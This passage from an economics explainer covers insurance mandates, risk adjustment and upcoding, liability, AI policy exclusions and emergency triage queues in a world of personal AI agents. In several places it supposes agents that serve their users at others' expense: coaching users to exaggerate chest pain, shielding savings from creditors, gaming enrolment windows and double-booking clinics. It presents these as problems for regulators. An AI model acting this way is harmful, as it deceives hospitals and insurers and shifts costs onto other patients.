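| Direct danger | Liability, with insurance priced by how much care people take |
| Scarce protection | Common triage protocols, audits, limits on requests |
| Failing together | Insurers' reserves, limits on how many customers share one model |

Legislators wrote most of these rules for people who forget deadlines and skip the small print. A good agent does neither, so some rules that work now will need to be stricter.

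### Making everyone join the pool

An insurance mandate charges people a penalty for going without cover. In the original five-person pool, everyone had a risk margin of $800, and only Dan and Eve stayed insured, at $4,500. A penalty of $1,200 would bring all five back at $3,000, because even Amy, who values cover least, at $1,800, would pay up to $1,200 more to avoid the penalty. Cleo, Dan and Eve would gain a total of $3,800. Amy would be $1,200 worse off than she was without insurance, and Ben $200.

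A $500 penalty would work only partly. Cleo would join and the price would settle at $4,000, but Amy and Ben would each rather pay the penalty and stay uninsured.

Massachusetts introduced a health insurance mandate in its 2006 health reform. Since 1996 the state had required the larger insurers to accept anyone, and insurers selling to individuals had to charge people of the same age the same price, so healthy people had good reason to go without insurance. In *Adverse Selection and an Individual Mandate*, Hackmann, Kolstad and Kowalski (2013) compared Massachusetts with the rest of the country before and after the reform, looking at people who had no insurance offer from an employer and earned more than three times the poverty line.

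| | Before the reform | Change due to the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Share with insurance | 70.3% | +19.4 percentage points |
| Average annual premium | $5,871 | −$1,143 |
| Average annual claims per member | $5,271 | −$621 |

Average claims fell because the people who joined were healthier. Based on the figures, the newcomers claimed about $2,400 a year each, less than half as much as existing members. The response of enrolment to the price and the penalty suggests that they valued their cover at roughly $4,700, so insuring each of them produced a gain of about $2,300. Spread over everyone in the market, the total gain is $442 per person a year. Hackmann and colleagues attribute $335 of it to reduced adverse selection and $107 to lower insurer profit margins. In the published version, Hackmann, Kolstad and Kowalski (2015) lowered their estimate of the statewide gain from reduced selection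 from $71 million a year to $51.1 million.

This is some of the best evidence that a mandate can repair an insurance pool, but it has weaknesses. The reform also created an exchange and changed how insurers set prices, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The coverage rates depend partly on a survey that included only 320 people from the state's individual market.

The 2013 version put the ideal penalty at $2,190 a year, high enough to get everyone to buy cover. A penalty can also be too high, pushing people to buy cover that costs more to provide than it is worth to them.

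Agents would look harder than people do for ways around a mandate. Some people probably buy insurance just because the law requires it, while Amy's agent would compare the penalty with the premium and look for an exemption, of which Massachusetts allowed several. The federal penalty gives an agent no reason to comply, since Congress cut it to zero starting in 2019. Enrolling everyone automatically and collecting the money through taxes would leave an agent far fewer ways to avoid paying, but Amy would still pay for other people's claims.

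A subsidy could keep Amy insured without making her worse off. If the government gave each of the five buyers $1,200, all of them would buy insurance at $3,000, and taxpayers would pay $6,000. Subsidies are also the fairer way to insure people with little to lose, since a mandate alone would make them spend their savings mainly to protect a hospital.

Agents should make subsidies work better, because they can claim money that people overlook. But a subsidy that rises with premiums, as California's does, gives buyers and their agents less reason to resist a price increase. When Saltzman and colleagues replaced it with a fixed amount in their simulation, insurers had less power to exploit inertia, and ending inertia lowered premiums by 8.9%, compared with 13.2% under the original subsidy. With a fixed subsidy, however, buyers pay all of any later price increase.

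### Can a mandate ruin the better plans?

Bringing healthy people into an insurance market can make generous coverage harder to buy. Geruso, Layton and colleagues (2019), in *The Two Margin Problem in Insurance Markets*, explain that the people a mandate brings in tend to choose the cheapest plan. Their low claims reduce its price further. This widens the price gap between it and the generous plan, so some members of the generous plan switch to the cheaper one, starting with the healthier members.

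Geruso and colleagues estimated demand and costs from Massachusetts's subsidised health insurance market for people on low incomes and simulated different rules. In the simulations, a mandate strong enough to insure everyone raised enrolment by 40 percentage points but could eliminate the generous plans. Those plans did not disappear in Massachusetts itself, which paid larger subsidies to people who chose more expensive plans.

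A government could instead ban thin plans by setting minimum benefits. Agents would then have fewer ways to separate healthy users from sick ones. But healthy people who wanted only basic cover might leave, and in the simulations minimum standards cut participation by as much as 79%. A ban therefore needs to be paired with a strong mandate or generous subsidies.

### How a transfer removes the price penalty

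Risk adjustment keeps both thin and generous plans on sale and moves money between them. Suppose expected claims are $2,000 for a healthy person and $8,000 for a sick person. Two plans have 100 members each, with 20 sick members in the thin plan and 60 in the generous plan. The generous plan's better cover also adds $500 per member to its costs.

| Per member | Thin plan | Generous plan |
|---|---|---|
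| Average expected claims | $3,200 | $5,600 |
| Cost of better cover | $0 | $500 |
| Break-even premium without risk adjustment | $3,200 | $6,100 |
| Transfer | pays $1,200 | receives $1,200 |
| Break-even premium with risk adjustment | $4,400 | $4,900 |

Expected claims average $4,400 across both plans. The plan with the lower average pays the difference between its own average and $4,400, and the plan with the higher average receives the difference. Before the transfer, someone choosing the generous plan pays $2,900 more than they would for the other plan, mostly because its other members are sick. After the transfer, they pay $500 more, which is the cost of the better cover.

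Members of the thin plan pay for this. A healthy person with a risk margin of $1,500 would buy the thin plan at $3,200, but at $4,400 would not buy it and might go uninsured. Geruso and colleagues therefore recommend strong risk adjustment only alongside a strong mandate.

These transfers are large in practice. *Insurers owe $11.2B in 2025 ACA risk-adjustment charges*, from Becker's, reports that insurers with healthier members owed $11.2 billion for 2025 to insurers with sicker ones under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law behind exchanges like California's.

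### How insurers game risk adjustment

The formula has no direct measure of how sick people are, so it relies largely on the diagnoses that insurers report. If the thin plan records 10 of its healthy members as sick, its average appears to be $3,800 and the average for both plans $4,700. The transfer falls from $1,200 to $900 per member. The thin plan can now charge $4,100 while the generous plan has to charge $5,200, although nobody's health has changed.

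Medicare Advantage gives private insurers a similar incentive, because the government pays them more for members with more diagnoses. Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, found that members' risk scores were 6% to 16% higher than they would have been in standard Medicare, where most payments to doctors don't depend on diagnoses. The effect was larger where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated.

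Regulators have reduced the problem but not solved it. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, estimates in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that risk scores will be about 10% too high in 2026. The government cuts all scores by 5.9%, but they remain about 4% too high, and that excess costs $22 billion. The uniform cut is also unfair to insurers that exaggerate less. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose scores were inflated by less than the cut, while eight companies' scores were more than 20% too high.

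Insurers dispute these estimates. In a memo from the Better Medicare Alliance, an industry group, Buck (2026) cites an analysis in which leaders of the agency that runs Medicare put the difference in coding at only 1.5% to 2%.

Selection that the formula misses costs even more, $57 billion by MedPAC's estimate. People who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join private plans, which then receive too much for them. This can happen without any dishonesty, for instance when one of two people with the same diagnosis goes to the doctor less.

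Personal agents could make both problems worse. An agent that knows how often its user sees a doctor can sort people by differences the formula doesn't measure. According to the review *Navigating adverse selection and moral hazard in health insurance*, "selection follows whichever margin is left unpriced". MedPAC finds that plans with inflated scores can afford to offer more, so an agent looking for the best benefits would also tend to favor those plans.

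Overpayments to private insurers will raise premiums by about $175 per person in 2026 for everyone in Medicare, including people who never chose a private plan.

A better formula could close some of these gaps. In *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of 2 Billion* (2015), from the University of Texas at Austin, Geruso suggests giving less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate. That would make cheating less profitable, but insurers would also receive less for people who really have those conditions. Reimbursing insurers for each member's actual costs would leave little to manipulate, but it would also give them little reason to control spending.

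### Stopping people from waiting until they're ill

Enrolment windows keep people from waiting until they need care to buy health insurance. Exchange plans accept new members only at a set time of year, or after an event such as losing a job. An agent can't easily enrol someone outside these periods, but it can plan for them.

Suppose a generous health plan costs $1,500 more a year than a basic one and would pay $4,000 more towards an operation that can wait until January. The agent moves its user to the generous plan for a year and then back. The user gains $2,500, mostly at the expense of the plan's other members.

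If people had to keep a plan for three years, the upgrade would cost $4,500 and no longer pay for itself. But someone who chose the thin plan and then became seriously ill would be stuck with it. By preventing people from switching plans, the rule could also raise prices, as inertia did in the California simulation.

### Making people pay for the danger they cause

Nobody sues a healthy person for leaving an insurance pool, but the victim of a car crash can sue the driver. If drivers had to pay for all the harm they caused, an agent loyal to its user would treat danger to pedestrians as a cost to that user.

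This fails when the user can't pay. Suppose a gentler driving style costs a car's owner $200 a year in lost time and halves a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing someone. At the $5.8 million per life used earlier, the gentler style prevents $290 of expected harm a year, so it is worth choosing. But if the owner has only $100,000 to lose, it saves them only $5 a year in expected damages. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. People who can't pay for the harm they might cause take too little care and do too many dangerous things.

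Compulsory insurance can solve the problem if the insurer can see how carefully the car drives. With full cover, the insurer would charge at least $580 a year for the brisk style and $290 for the gentle one, so the owner would save $290 by giving up $200 of time. But with the $25,000 limit that many states allowed in 2010, the discount for driving gently would be only $1.25. If the insurer can't tell the styles apart, it charges the same for both, and an insured owner has even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one.

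Software could make care much easier to price, because an insurer could read a car's settings and logs, whereas it can't inspect a person's habits before a crash. Monitoring can also encourage care, as it did in Jin and Vasserman's study. But insurers would have to choose carefully what they measure, because an agent that earned a discount for gentle braking might still pass too close to cyclists.

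Compulsory insurance protects victims even when an agent moves its user's savings out of creditors' reach, because the insurer pays regardless of how much money the user has left. But it would hurt people who can barely afford a car now. Some would have to stop driving, and others would drive without insurance, leaving their victims no better off than before.

Governments can also make the developer liable. A developer usually has more money than a car owner and can change the behaviour of every car at once. But a flaw that affects the whole fleet could bankrupt the developer too, so the victims would also depend on insurance.

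### Will insurers cover what AI agents do?

Until recently, many business insurance policies covered losses caused by AI because they did not exclude them. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it to how insurers unintentionally covered hacking losses twenty years ago, before they excluded those losses from ordinary policies and sold separate policies for them.

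In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes what each removes:

- The broadest excludes injuries, property damage, and harms such as defamation.
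- A second excludes only harms of the last kind.
- A third excludes injuries and property damage under the cover for a company's products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code. This definition would include most personal agents. A lawyer interviewed by Jergler has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but such requests don't show how many policies contain them.

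Insurers' two main concerns about AI are that they have few past claims to base a price on and that one mistake can produce thousands of claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that passes a whole production run of faulty goods before anyone notices.

Cyber insurers, who cover hacking and computer failures, have been more willing to keep AI in their policies. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most were clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI. The difficult cases involve an agent that causes a loss using access its owner gave it, because there may be no break-in for the policy to cover. Some insurers were discussing exclusions for these cases and for losses that a single model causes at many companies.

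Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL also offer separate AI policies, which cover problems such as false outputs or a model that performs worse than promised. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in Hinton's (2026) *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, thinks most companies haven't bought one and many have lost the cover they had. Her company aims to supply insurers with the evidence they need to price AI risks, so she has a stake in the subject.

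Insurance that excludes shared failures is cheaper because it doesn't pay out when people need it most. In the earlier example of 10,000 users who share one model, full coverage costs an average of $1,056 per user, and excluding the model's rare flaw saves each user only $96. But in a year when the flaw causes failures, about 1,000 people would lose an uninsured $96,000 each.

An insurer that covered the flaw would need about $95 million beyond that year's premiums. It could hold reserves, buy insurance of its own, or limit how many of its customers use the same model, but each of these would raise the price. A price-conscious agent would probably pick the policy with the exclusion, since it costs less every year and the exclusion would rarely apply. Regulators could prevent this by requiring policies that cover harm to other people to cover shared failures too, and everyone who uses an agent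 would then pay more.

Broad exclusions also bring back the judgment-proof problem. If an agent working for a small company injures someone and the company's policy excludes AI, the victim can collect only what the company owns. The company itself may not know whether it is covered. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned of "real confusion and uncertainty".

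Risk adjustment has had the same problem, because an insurer that owes a transfer can go broke. A memo from CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, cites a 2023 report that the insurer Bright Health owed the government $380 million in delayed payments. Other insurers were counting on money like this to pay for their sicker members.

### Protecting the queue

Emergency departments' best protection against agents that exaggerate is the common triage protocol they already use. Agents have little influence over a nurse's measurements, but they can learn which symptoms count on the patient's word alone, such as severe chest pain, and coach users to report them. Giving less weight to symptoms that nobody can measure would stop this, but it would harm patients whose emergencies don't show up in the measurements.

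Audits can catch coaching without that drawback. Exaggeration is much easier to detect across an agent's users than to prove in a single patient. Suppose 15% of patients report severe chest pain. Among 1,000 patients from one agent, chance would rarely move that figure by more than about two percentage points. A rate of 30% would therefore be a strong warning sign, but not proof, because worried people may be more likely to use the agent. The hospital would have to compare the agent's patients with others who had similar test results. It could then fine the developer, which would be fairer than ignoring the agent's future reports, because that would also harm honest users who are ill.

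Priority rules need the same checks when doctors make the requests. For liver transplants, blood tests largely replaced the doctor's judgement. Where no objective measure can do that, an audit can compare how often each hospital claims an exception and how its patients fare afterwards.

Ordinary appointments have less protection, because an agent can book several in seconds and cancel the ones its user doesn't want. Suppose 100 people each need one appointment and local clinics have 120. If every agent books two, the first 60 people take them all and the other 40 get nothing until somebody cancels. A limit of one booking per patient would give everyone an appointment, with 20 left over. The limit would have to apply to patients rather than agents, because a user can easily run several agents. Clinics would therefore need to check identities across all their bookings, which would take away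 some of patients' privacy and could exclude people without documents.

A charge would also discourage unnecessary requests, but it works badly in emergencies. In the triage example, a fee equal to the burden on other patients would lead a loyal agent to give the same advice as an agent that counted that burden in full. But the fee might keep a poor patient with a heart attack at home, while hardly affecting a rich one.

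The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which in the 1970s assigned American families to plans that charged different amounts for care, supports this worry. Charges reduced the use of effective care about as much as the use of less effective care. An agent with a good estimate of the danger might make better decisions than those families, but it couldn't help a user who didn't have the money. A deposit on routine appointments, refunded to anyone who turns up or cancels early, would discourage duplicate bookings with much less danger. Clinics could waive it for people who can't afford it.
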